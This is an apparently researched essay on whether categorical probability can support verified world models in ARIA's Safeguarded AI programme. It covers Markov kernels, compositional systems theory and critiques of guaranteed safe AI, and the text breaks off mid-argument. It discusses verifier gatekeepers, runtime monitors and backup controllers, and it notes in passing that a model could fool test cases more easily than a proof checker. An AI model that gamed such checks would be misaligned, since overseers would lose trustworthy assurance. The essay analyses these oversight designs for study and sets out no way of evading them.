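# Whether categorical probability can underpin scalable verified world modelling

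## What a verified world model is, and how categorical probability describes one

Categorical probability is the study of probability using category theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how things compose. Researchers treat a probabilistic model as a component with inputs and outputs, and look for laws that hold however such components are connected. Comfort and Lemay (2025), in *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss*, trace the field to the mathematicians Lawvere and Giry and say it took off in the late 2010s. Most of its users were theorists working on the foundations of statistics or on the meaning of programs that draw random numbers.

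A newer use is in AI safety, where researchers hope to write world models in a language built on these laws, and to make the models large and exact enough to prove things about an AI-controlled system acting inside them. A world model, in this sense, is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings respond to actions, including what is uncertain. Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase more loosely, for a neural network that predicts what happens next. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds teams to define modelling languages of this kind. Sceptics doubt that the approach can work far beyond small examples.

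### World model, specification, verifier

These models would be used in a design called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) splits it into three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification states precisely which behaviours are acceptable, often as a bound on the probability of harm. The verifier checks the AI system against both and, in the strongest case, produces a certificate, a mathematical object whose validity others can check and which implies that the specification holds in the model. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

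In their formal version, the world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A specification takes a policy (the rule by which the AI system picks its actions) together with a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in some permitted range. Because the world model returns a set rather than a single distribution, the modeller doesn't have to commit to exact probabilities for things they don't know, such as what a human operator will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

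So "verified" describes the AI system's behaviour inside the model. The certificate does not show that the model fits the world. The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues requires a guarantee "with respect to the world model", and separately requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, they want a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that allows at least everything the real system can do. A bound proved in such a model also holds for the real system, but one still has to show that the over-approximation is sound.

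They also give a simple formula for the gap. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and each step is a day, this bound is about 0.69 after a year. Because the guarantee is weak even when the proof is flawless, Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that check for signs of model error while the system runs, with a trusted backup controller to take over. They also suggest certifying the system for a short period and then renewing the certificate, which keeps n small.

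They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model partly by arguing that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, since explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

World models also differ in how much trust they deserve. On the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3. Level 4 is for models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law, so "verified" there describes the model itself. Experts can audit a model only if it is written in a language with a definite meaning. Categorical probability is a candidate for the rules such a language should obey.

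### Kernels, and a warehouse that runs out of stock

The basic component is the Markov kernel, or kernel, a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems on sufficient statistics*, suggests thinking of it as a "noisy map", a function whose output may be random. With finitely many inputs and outputs, a kernel is a stochastic matrix, a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. No entry is negative, and each row sums to 1.

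Take a warehouse that depends on a daily delivery. On any day a storm has probability 0.1. The delivery is late with probability 0.5 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise. If it is late, the warehouse runs out of stock with probability 0.4, and if it is on time, with probability 0.02. That gives two kernels. The first goes from weather to delivery:

| Weather | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
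| No storm | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The second goes from delivery to stock:

| Delivery | Stockout | In stock |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| On time | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The weather forecast is also a kernel. It has no input, so its table has a single row, (0.1, 0.9). Categorical probability treats every probability distribution as a kernel with no input.

Sequential composition feeds the output of one kernel into the next. To get the probability of a final outcome z from an input x, one sums over every intermediate value y the probability of y given x times the probability of z given y. For finite tables this is matrix multiplication. Multiplying the weather row by the first matrix gives

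P(late) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

and multiplying the resulting row, (0.14, 0.86), by the second gives

P(stockout) = 0.14 × 0.4 + 0.86 × 0.02 = 0.056 + 0.0172 = 0.0732.

Multiplying the two matrices first gives a single kernel from weather to stock, with a stockout probability of 0.21 in a storm and 0.058 otherwise. Averaging over the weather then gives 0.0732 again.

Here is the three-part design in miniature. Let the specification be that a stockout has probability at most 0.08 on any day. The model meets it, and the arithmetic above is the certificate, which a reader can check by hand. Now suppose that storms in fact come with probability 0.3. The true stockout probability is 0.1036 and the warehouse breaks its specification, while every line of the certificate remains correct. A more careful modeller might claim only that the storm probability lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2.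 The worst case in that range is 0.0884, so the bound of 0.08 no longer goes through and a bound of 0.09 does. The wider model is safer to rely on and proves less. (For longer chains one needs a general measure of how wrong a kernel is, such as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

Parallel composition combines two kernels that don't influence each other by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a second warehouse has the same figures. If it is in another country with independent weather, both deliveries are late with probability 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. If the warehouses share the same weather, that weather must go to both delivery kernels. The theory does this with a copying kernel, which takes a value and returns two identical values with certainty. Both deliveries are then late with probability 0.25 if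 there is a storm and 0.01 if there isn't, so the joint probability is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.034. A modeller who treated the shared weather as two independent weathers would understate the risk by about 40 per cent.

Discarding, the counterpart to copying, is a kernel that takes a value and returns nothing. Discarding all but one of the quantities in a joint distribution gives the distribution of the one that remains.

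### Drawing the model, and running it backwards

A string diagram represents a composed model as boxes and wires. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, draw theirs from the bottom up. The warehouse diagram drawn this way starts with a triangle for the weather forecast, which has no wire going in. A wire for the weather runs up from the triangle into a box for the delivery kernel. A second wire, carrying "late" or "on time", runs from that box into the box for the stock kernel, and a last wire comes out at the top. Boxes in sequence are stacked, and boxes in parallel stand side by side.

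This diagram ends in a single wire, so it gives the probability of a stockout and loses track of the delivery. To keep both, one puts a dot on the middle wire, which splits there. One branch goes into the stock box as before and the other runs straight to the top. The diagram now has two outputs and stands for the joint distribution:

| | Stockout | In stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
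| On time | 0.0172 | 0.8428 | 0.86 |
| Total | 0.0732 | 0.9268 | 1 |

The totals alone do not determine the entries in the body of the table. If lateness and stockouts were independent, the top left entry would be 0.14 × 0.0732, or about 0.010, less than a fifth of its actual value.

Conditioning means revising a distribution in the light of an observation, and the revised distribution is the posterior. Suppose the warehouse manager finds the shelves empty and wants to know whether the delivery was late. She keeps the stockout column and divides by its total:

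P(late given stockout) = 0.056 / 0.0732 = 0.765.

The probability was 0.14 before she looked. Had she found the shelves full, the same step in the other column would give 0.084 / 0.9268, or about 0.091. The two answers and their complements form a new table whose rows sum to 1, which is a kernel that runs backwards, from stock to delivery. Cho and Jacobs summarise this with the informal equation "joint = conditional · marginal", and they call the step that extracts the conditional from the joint disintegration. They define it purely in diagrams, where a conditional is any kernel that rebuilds the joint distribution when one copies the observed value and feeds one copy into the kernel.

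Conditioning is harder to fit into a theory of composition than the other operations because it involves division. The number 0.0732 depends on the weather, the delivery and the stock kernel together, so one cannot in general condition each piece of a model separately and join the results. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) draws a shaded box around the part of a diagram where the division has not yet been done, and proves rules for shrinking the box and, in suitable cases, removing it. On part of a standard medical network for childhood heart and lung disease, these rules give a full backward kernel with six rows, one for each combination of evidence. Confirming it with a conventional package took six separate queries.

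If the model gave stockouts probability zero, the manager's calculation would divide by zero. In Fritz's framework, a conditional on such evidence can take any value, so it is not unique. Jacobs and colleagues prefer to leave it undefined, which they find more natural because nobody can update on something they hold to be impossible. Leaving it undefined looks better for safety work, because an observation with probability zero under the model is the clearest sign a monitor could get that the model is wrong, and an arbitrary posterior would hide it.

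### Markov categories

The definition of a Markov category collects the rules that the warehouse calculations used without comment, and drops the numbers. Fritz gave it the name, building on earlier work by Golubtsov and on Cho and Jacobs, who had called much the same thing an affine CD-category ("CD" for copy and discard). It consists of types, such as "weather", and of arrows between types that behave like kernels. One can join the arrows in sequence and in parallel, and each type has a copy arrow and a discard arrow. These have to satisfy a short list of laws:

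- Grouping does not matter when one joins arrows in sequence or in parallel, and wires may cross.
- Copying a value and discarding one of the copies is the same as doing nothing. The two copies are interchangeable, and to make three copies one may copy either of the first two again.
- Copying or discarding a pair amounts to copying or discarding each member of it.
- Running any arrow and then discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

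The last law is the abstract form of the requirement that each row sums to 1. Because of this law, someone who only cares whether the delivery is late can erase the stock box and everything above it from the diagram, and P(late) will still be 0.14.

The axioms deliberately don't require that running a kernel and copying its output be the same as copying the input and running the kernel twice, because the two generally differ. If a storm has probability 0.1, drawing the weather once and copying it gives two storms with probability 0.1, while drawing it twice independently gives two storms with probability 0.01. Deterministic kernels are exactly those for which the two procedures agree, so the theory can identify randomness without referring to probabilities.

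Cho and Jacobs cite a theorem that makes the diagrams rigorous for the rules on sequence, parallel and crossing wires. An equation between two composites follows from these rules exactly when one diagram can be turned into the other by bending and sliding. The laws for copying and discarding add further permitted moves, so a chain of redrawings is a proof. Fritz values the approach for its generality and does not regard the diagrams as a central selling point.

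### What the abstraction adds to matrix multiplication

Categorical probability adds very little to the warehouse example, where two small matrices are enough to do the sums. It is more useful when parts of a model are not finite tables, because the same laws hold for several other kinds of uncertainty.

Gaussian models are the cleanest case. A kernel takes a vector of numbers, applies a linear map, and adds normally distributed noise. Suppose a delivery's delay is 2 times the wind speed (in suitable units) plus noise with mean 1 and variance 1, and its cost is 3 times the delay plus noise with mean 5 and variance 4. Composing the two gives a cost of 6 times the wind speed, plus noise with mean 3 × 1 + 5 = 8 and variance 9 × 1 + 4 = 13. The delay can take infinitely many values, so composition does not sum over them, but it still obeys every law above. Conditioning also works. If the wind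 speed starts with mean 0 and variance 1, then observing a delay of y changes its mean to 0.4(y − 1) and its variance to 0.2. Comfort and Lemay give the general formula, which uses a generalised matrix inverse in place of division.

Another of Fritz's examples uses only the entries 0 and 1, for "impossible" and "possible", with the convention that 1 + 1 = 1. This version is uninformative for the warehouse, because no entry in its tables is 0 and so everything is possible. But an engineer who wants to show that two valves can never be open together needs exactly this version. Fritz's framework also covers kernels between general measurable spaces, the usual setting of probability theory, and processes that unfold over time. He compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code, and his axioms to a higher-level language. Any theorem he proves from the axioms holds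 in every setting that satisfies them.

Conditioning is not among the basic laws, and it is not available in every category. Conditionals exist for finite tables, Gaussian kernels and standard Borel spaces, a large class of well-behaved spaces. They can fail to exist in the category of all measurable spaces. Cho and Jacobs add that a conditional may not be computable even where it exists.

The laws also don't supply an algorithm. They guarantee that the two ways of computing 0.0732 agree, but they don't determine which to use. The choice hardly matters with two states per stage, but with a thousand, starting from the weather row takes about two million multiplications, while multiplying the two matrices first takes about a billion. A person or program has to find an efficient order, and for models that branch and rejoin, inference can require a lot of computation in any order. Jacobs and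 colleagues still had to compute the entries of their six-row kernel after they had finished with the diagrams.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of ARIA's programme as revised in May 2026, Ammann asks for a modelling language that can combine discrete control, continuous dynamics and neural components, allow infinite state spaces, and represent both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The language should also have operators for composing models, a formal semantics, and enough structure for AI agents and human experts to reason about the results efficiently. Fritz's axioms directly address composition and the different kinds of uncertainty. They don't directly help with efficiency, and a probabilistic programming language with fast inference but no categorical semantics might serve a working modeller better. The dispute is over which of these properties are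 necessary for verifying systems much larger than a warehouse, and which are merely desirable.

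## The case for a category-theoretic language in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has funded theorists for two years to work out how to compose models of different kinds. Over the same period, it has cancelled one of the programme's technical areas, redirected the programme's applications and changed its director. The argument for a category-theoretic foundation has remained largely the same.

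### Many formalisms, one substrate

A power grid combines switching software, currents that follow differential equations, demand that fluctuates at random and perhaps a neural controller, and each has its own modelling tradition. Ammann lists differential equations, Markov processes (in which the next state is random and depends only on the present one), Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur), probabilistic graphical models and hybrid automata (machines that switch between modes, with different continuous behaviour in each). If the programme hard-coded one of these, it would limit what anybody could verify with its tools. She therefore wants a common language in which people can define, combine and refine the specialised ones.

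Connecting five formalisms pairwise takes twenty one-way translators, while connecting each to a shared substrate takes five. The saving is useful only if the translations keep enough of each formalism's structure to reason with, which is the hard part.

In its *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024), ARIA judged Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, and DTDL, a format for describing digital twins, inadequate for expressing probabilistic models or tracking their versions, and even less able to express proofs about neural controllers. ARIA put its hopes in "category-theoretic algebras of system composition", together with AI models' growing ability to write code and proofs.

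Ammann argues for category theory on the grounds that the formalisms have diagrams in common. Graphs, syntax trees, Petri nets, string diagrams, hybrid automata and electronic circuits are all "collections of objects related under specific rules", which is roughly what a category theorist means by a diagram. This alone is a weak argument, since a family tree also qualifies. Arrows can also have incompatible meanings in different formalisms. In a Petri net an arrow means that an event consumes or produces a token, while in a graphical model it marks a probabilistic dependence. The stronger argument is about composition. Category theorists look for meanings under which the meaning of a joined diagram follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are joined, as the weather-to-stock kernel followed from two small tables. The bet is that such meanings exist for all the formalisms that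 matter, with translations between them that preserve the way diagrams are joined.

Ammann writes that the programme, in its most ambitious form, aims for something like the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. Codd described data as tables and queries as a small set of operations on tables, without specifying how a computer stores them. Because the operations obey algebraic laws, database software can rearrange a query into a faster one with the same answer, for instance by picking out one customer's rows before it joins two large tables. The model became the basis for SQL and a whole industry. Ammann wants a comparable foundation for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users.

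The comparison fits the warehouse example, where choosing the order of multiplication is exactly this kind of rearrangement. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the time a database needs for a fixed query grows only moderately with the size of its tables, and there is no such guarantee for computing probabilities in a large model.

### What the substrate has to represent

The infinite state spaces Ammann asks for include some where no finite list of numbers can describe a state. Her only restriction is that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The real line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it. Compact pieces matter because a verifier can cover each one with finitely many small cells and check a bound cell by cell. The restriction excludes some natural models, such as the set of all continuous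 temperature profiles along a pipe, with the usual notion of distance. The profiles whose steepness has some finite limit form a σ-compact set, so a modeller could work with those.

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, and the substrate has to represent it alongside Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities. The storm probability between 0.05 and 0.2 was a simple Knightian case, but composition makes such cases harder. Suppose we want the maximum probability of a storm today and none tomorrow. If the same unknown storm probability applies to both days, the maximum is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the probability can change from day to day within the range, the maximum is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. A language for both kinds of uncertainty has to record which assumption the modeller is making, much as the shared weather had to pass through a copying kernel.

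### DOTS, step by step

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, May 2025) sets out the programme's general theory of composition, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). An operad is a collection of operations that each take several inputs, with rules for substituting one operation into another. In DOTS, the operations are ways of joining systems. Sophie Libkind works at the Topos Institute, a research non-profit, and David Jaz Myers at its British sister organisation. The two lead ARIA's theory area together, according to MATS's page *Sophie Libkind*.

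Libkind and Myers say that a theory of systems has to specify what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces connect, how systems compose, and how one system can simulate or simplify another. They don't fix a single definition of "system" because different problems need different notions. One of the two examples they treat in detail is the deterministic Moore machine, which has a state, updates it in response to an input, and shows an output that depends only on the state.

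A warehouse can be modelled as a Moore machine. Its state is its stock in tonnes, its input is the day's delivery, and its output is the stock level it reports. If it sells half its stock each day and takes in a delivery, tomorrow's stock is half of today's plus today's delivery. The supplier is another Moore machine. Its input is the reported stock, and its state, which it also outputs, is the load on its lorry. Suppose the next day's load is 50 tonnes minus 0.3 times the reported stock.

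Each machine's interface is the set of inputs it accepts and the set of outputs it shows. The rest of the world interacts with the machine only through this interface, so a manager could replace the supplier with another that has the same interface without changing the warehouse.

An interaction describes how to connect interfaces but does not contain the machines themselves. Here it sends the supplier's load to the warehouse, sends the reported stock to the supplier, and shows the stock to an outside auditor. Libkind and Myers give every interaction an inner interface, into which systems plug, and an outer interface, which the combined system exposes. Plugging in the warehouse and the supplier produces a new Moore machine with no input and one output, whose state is a pair of numbers. One can then plug this machine into a larger interaction. In the formalism, a system is an arrow that ends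 at its interface and an interaction is an arrow from the inner interface to the outer one, so plugging in is ordinary composition of arrows.

The same steps work for other formalisms, with different details. Petri nets are joined by gluing some of their parts together, and some physical models by sharing variables. A Moore machine whose update rule is a Markov kernel is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty.

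"Double" refers to a second kind of arrow, the map between systems. A map can express that a coarse model simplifies a detailed one, that a system has a certain steady state, or that it has a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove stability (the function assigns each state a number that never increases as the system runs). Earlier operadic accounts of composition mostly left maps out. In DOTS, maps compose along the same interactions as systems do, provided the maps between interfaces are compatible with the interaction.

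### What a verifier could skip

A compositionality theorem is a method for deriving facts about a joined system from facts about its components and the way they interact. Suppose the specification is that stock always stays between 40 and 100 tonnes. The verifier needs two checks:

- If stock is between 40 and 100 and the delivery is between 20 and 50, then tomorrow's stock is between 20 + 20 = 40 and 50 + 50 = 100.
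- If reported stock is between 40 and 100, then the supplier's next load is between 50 − 30 = 20 and 50 − 12 = 38, which is inside the range that the warehouse needs.

If both machines start within these ranges, they always stay within them. Each check assumes what the other establishes, but the reasoning isn't circular, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state, so if the ranges hold on one day, they hold on the next. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Myers (2025), in *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, proposes treating certified systems as systems in their own right that can connect only through certified couplings. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, apply the approach to Lyapunov functions.

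The verifier has avoided listing the joint states. Rounded to a tenth of a tonne, the warehouse has about 1,000 states and the lorry about 500, so together they have about 500,000. Ten lorries alone would have about 10²⁷ joint states, too many for any computer to list, but checking ten suppliers separately takes ten small calculations.

Component checks can miss facts about the whole system. The warehouse and supplier settle at a stock of 62.5 tonnes, which neither check reveals. A check can also fail even though the joined system is safe. Suppose the supplier loads 45 tonnes minus 0.3 times the stock. When the warehouse is full, the load is only 15 tonnes, so the second check fails. The joined system is still safe, because so small a load arrives only when the warehouse has plenty of stock. Libkind and Myers accept this limit, writing that one cannot always characterise the behaviour of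 a whole from its parts, though one can often derive some of it. The theory also doesn't find the ranges 40 to 100 and 20 to 50. Somebody has to propose them, and the programme hopes that AI agents will.

DOTS is not yet the common substrate either. Each formalism has its own theory of systems, and a Petri net cannot connect to a Moore machine without a translation. Libkind and Myers give general methods for building translations, so whether five translators can replace twenty depends on how many useful translations those methods produce.

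Handling time is also difficult. A trajectory in DOTS is a map from a clock into the system, and *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) is about finding suitable clocks for random systems. In a March 2026 online discussion hosted by Capucci (2026) under the title *Category Theory*, one contributor reported that the 2025 version of DOTS works well when all components share one clock, but that distributed systems seem to need a different version. Concurrent and distributed software is among the things Ammann wants to verify next.

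### Money, projects and changes of plan

ARIA backs Safeguarded AI with £59m. David "davidad" Dalrymple, its first director, published the original thesis in early 2024, which set out three technical areas of tools, machine learning, and applications. He wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

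ARIA funded 22 theory projects and had marked seven of them as closed by September 2026. Together the teams were to produce one "dissertation-length definition" of the programme's languages. Several projects have little to do with category theory, such as Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham on certificates for temporal logic and Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory. DOTS was central early on. In his February 2025 talk *Category-theoretic systems theory*, the philosopher David Corfield, whom ARIA also funds, put it "at the centre of our approach".

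The plan narrowed in November 2025, according to the mathematician John Baez's blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, 2025). Myers had been supposed to integrate the formalisms of many teams, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Now all but a few teams had left the main project and could work on whatever they liked. The main project kept a "categorical core" (software for programming with concepts from category theory), DOTS, and some example applications, one of them built on Petri nets whose tokens carry data. Baez was not involved and apologised in advance for errors, but his account is compatible with ARIA's list, since a team can keep its grant without contributing to the core. He writes in *safeguarded ai meeting* (2025) that his work on joining open systems, which his colleagues use to model epidemics, helped to inspire DOTS.

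Later the same month Dalrymple announced that he had stopped the selection for the main phase of the machine-learning area, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he would probably have selected no team, because he now expected frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Ammann puts the money moved to tooling at £18m. The decision makes the programme more dependent on general-purpose models, which were presumably trained on a great deal of Python and very little DOTS. Dalrymple's answer is to release the toolkit as open source so that AI companies can train their models on it. They might well want to, because a proof checker is much harder for a model to fool than a set of test cases.

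ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI from open release. Dalrymple became Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann, previously the programme's Technical Specialist, succeeded him as director and published the revised thesis in May 2026. She also gave up on an early international consensus about gatekeepers and made societal resilience the goal. Under a £20m call in ARIA's *funding opportunities*, three to six teams will each get roughly £2.5m to £3.5m to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then try to break the software.

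### The missing document

Baez wrote that Myers, Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to finish a 300-page "thesis" on the whole set-up by September 2026. This is presumably the definition ARIA had asked for, but it does not seem to be public as of early October 2026. ARIA still described the definition as an intended output in late September, and the Topos Institute has not announced it in its recent posts. Nachmany (2026) cited the 2025 paper in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, his lecture on the theory at the institute's seminar on 27 August. A draft may well be circulating among the teams.

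If the document follows ARIA's brief, it will give a syntax and a formal semantics for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Parts of the theory have come out separately, including the work on Lyapunov functions and *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote and which restates the 2025 construction in more general terms. Until the rest appears, outsiders can judge the general theory but not the language. In particular, they cannot tell what a large model would look like in it or how fast a machine could process one.

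### The Oxford project

Categorical probability has its own project, which Sam Staton led at Oxford from October 2024 to September 2026. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* lists three aims for the project's first year: imprecise probability, to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour; a theory of dynamical systems with random variables, for use in world models; and semantic version control, to track and merge changes to a model by what they mean.

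Version control matters for world models because merging edits can produce invalid probabilities. Suppose one modeller raises the probability of a late delivery in a storm from 0.5 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, while a colleague independently splits "on time" into "early" and "punctual" at 0.25 each. A tool that merges text might accept both edits and produce a row that sums to 1.1. A tool that treats the row as a probability distribution would report the conflict.

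Oxford lists no publications for the project, so it is hard to say how far the team met these aims or which results came from the grant. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Probabilistic Methods*, recommends a 2024 paper by Staton and Jack Liell-Cock, another member of the team, to people who work on formal reasoning under uncertainty. It is unclear whether ARIA funded that paper. The team calls categorical probability a "theoretical counterpart" to probabilistic programming, which it credits with practical success across the sciences, and doesn't present itself as a rival to Stan and Pyro.

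### How much of the programme needs category theory

The theory area depends directly on category theory. Without it there would be no common substrate and no DOTS, though some certificates would still be available. Ammann's list of certificates includes barrier functions and the output of automated logic solvers, both of which engineers used long before anyone proposed DOTS. Category theorists are offering a way to combine such certificates when the systems they cover are combined.

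The infrastructure area depends much less on category theory. Ammann wants a database in which AI agents store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, and which accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. Agents would work in parallel on their own copies and merge the results, and adding a fact would not force the database to recheck everything. Most of this draws on distributed databases, version control, compilers and proof assistants. She also names category theory, as a way to combine models of different kinds, but a team could build a useful proof database for ordinary software without it. The work on how humans audit specifications and who chooses them hardly needs it.

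Cybersecurity is the furthest removed. Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Researchers proved seL4 correct with a conventional proof assistant. If ARIA's new teams succeed, they will mostly have shown that AI makes such proofs easier to produce.

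A categorical substrate ought to help most with energy grids, supply chains and epidemics, which combine physical processes, software and chance. Ammann intends to move towards these systems as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, which leaves little time to test the substrate on anything large.

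## The sceptics' case against verified world models

Most published criticism concerns the goal of verified world models, and very little concerns category theory. Ammann considers the two most substantive critiques to be a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. She answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), written before she became the programme's director.

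Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a library that tests Python programs against general properties. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims. He and Dickson were also reacting to a bolder paper, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues that building AI systems to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence.

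### The problem moves into the model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model, a specification and a verifier "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why they expect that it would or wouldn't.

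The warehouse certificate illustrates his point, since its only contentious part was the storm probability. But moving the problem into the model can still help when the question about the model is easier than the original one, which depends on the domain. In the warehouse case it is easier, because a meteorologist can estimate the chance of a storm, while nobody can determine whether a neural controller is safe by inspecting its weights.

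Dickson thinks the question about the model is usually the harder one. Formal verification deduces conclusions from a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Engineers used formal tools on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

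Even with complete rules, a model would need a starting state to make predictions. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Measurement also falls far short of what is needed. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need more than a billion terabytes. Human behaviour is even harder to model. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know in advance who will read a reply or what they will do with it.

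### Sound instead of exact

Ammann replies that a safety guarantee needs only a sound over-approximation, not exact predictions. Her example is a model that implies that a temperature stays below 50 without specifying its exact value. Such a model doesn't need complete initial data either.

Dickson also accuses advocates of promising failure rates of zero. She calls this a false dichotomy between certainty and mere estimates. One can prove, for instance, that a subsystem has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C while operating. A weaker kind of proof shows only that a computation would reach a valid bound if it ran long enough, not how good the current estimate is.

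Electricity grids are among the domains she thinks suitable, and a transformer can serve as a test. Suppose that at the highest load its circuit breaker allows, it would settle at 55°C above the surrounding air. The air never exceeds 35°C, and the insulation is safe up to 100°C. The transformer's temperature always drifts towards the level that its present load would sustain, which is never more than 35 + 55 = 90°C. If it starts at or below 90°C, it therefore never exceeds 90°C. The modeller doesn't need to know what the customers are doing or the exact air temperature, and the bound leaves a margin of ten degrees.

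The bound is tight enough to use because the breaker limits the unknown load. Without a breaker, a cautious modeller might allow loads one and a half times as large. Heating grows roughly with the square of the load, so the temperature rise could reach 55 × 2.25, or about 124°C, and the bound would become 159°C. That bound is still sound, but a verifier that relied on it would reject every controller, including those that keep the load far below that level.

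Bounds can also loosen during the calculation. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods keep track of how the two are related. Another participant answers that tracking every correlation takes exponential time, and that simple intervals would give vacuous bounds for a large language model.

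Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods at best. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if a conservative backup controller is ready to take over. In this design, called a black-box simplex architecture, the verifier shows only that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the AI controller will always be safe. This could protect the transformer that has no breaker, because the backup would cut the load before the transformer overheated. The scheme suits slow, reversible harms, but not the release of a pathogen, which no backup controller can undo.

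### DNA, and people

The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that formally verify that their DNA is safe for humans, which he described as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies, in a comment on Ammann's post, that they meant only that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. That is much more feasible, but it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because the proof doesn't cover any of the biology, which the board has to judge when it writes the list.

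Dickson asks how a buyer can know, even given a correct proof about such a machine, that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but accepts that this requires being able to trust the hardware.

Her own proposal for viruses is more ambitious than a list. It would pair every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the outer membrane of human cells, and model each pair within a tiny patch of membrane to see whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect a human, so the check does not require simulating a whole body. She acknowledges that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. To recover some of what the check flags, she would stockpile antibodies against the suspect proteins and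 refuse synthesis only where no antibody works. She also says that this is too hard for current capabilities.

The harder problem, I would argue on the critics' behalf, is soundness.

The check works only if the list of ways into a cell is complete. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell surface, so a check that covered only proteins could pass a flu virus. A modeller can add sugars, but cannot prove that nothing else is missing. DNA can also do harm without any virus, for example by encoding a toxin. The modeller could guarantee soundness by treating every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, but this brings back the list of permitted sequences and forbids most new research. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly asks for a world model and specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's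 work.

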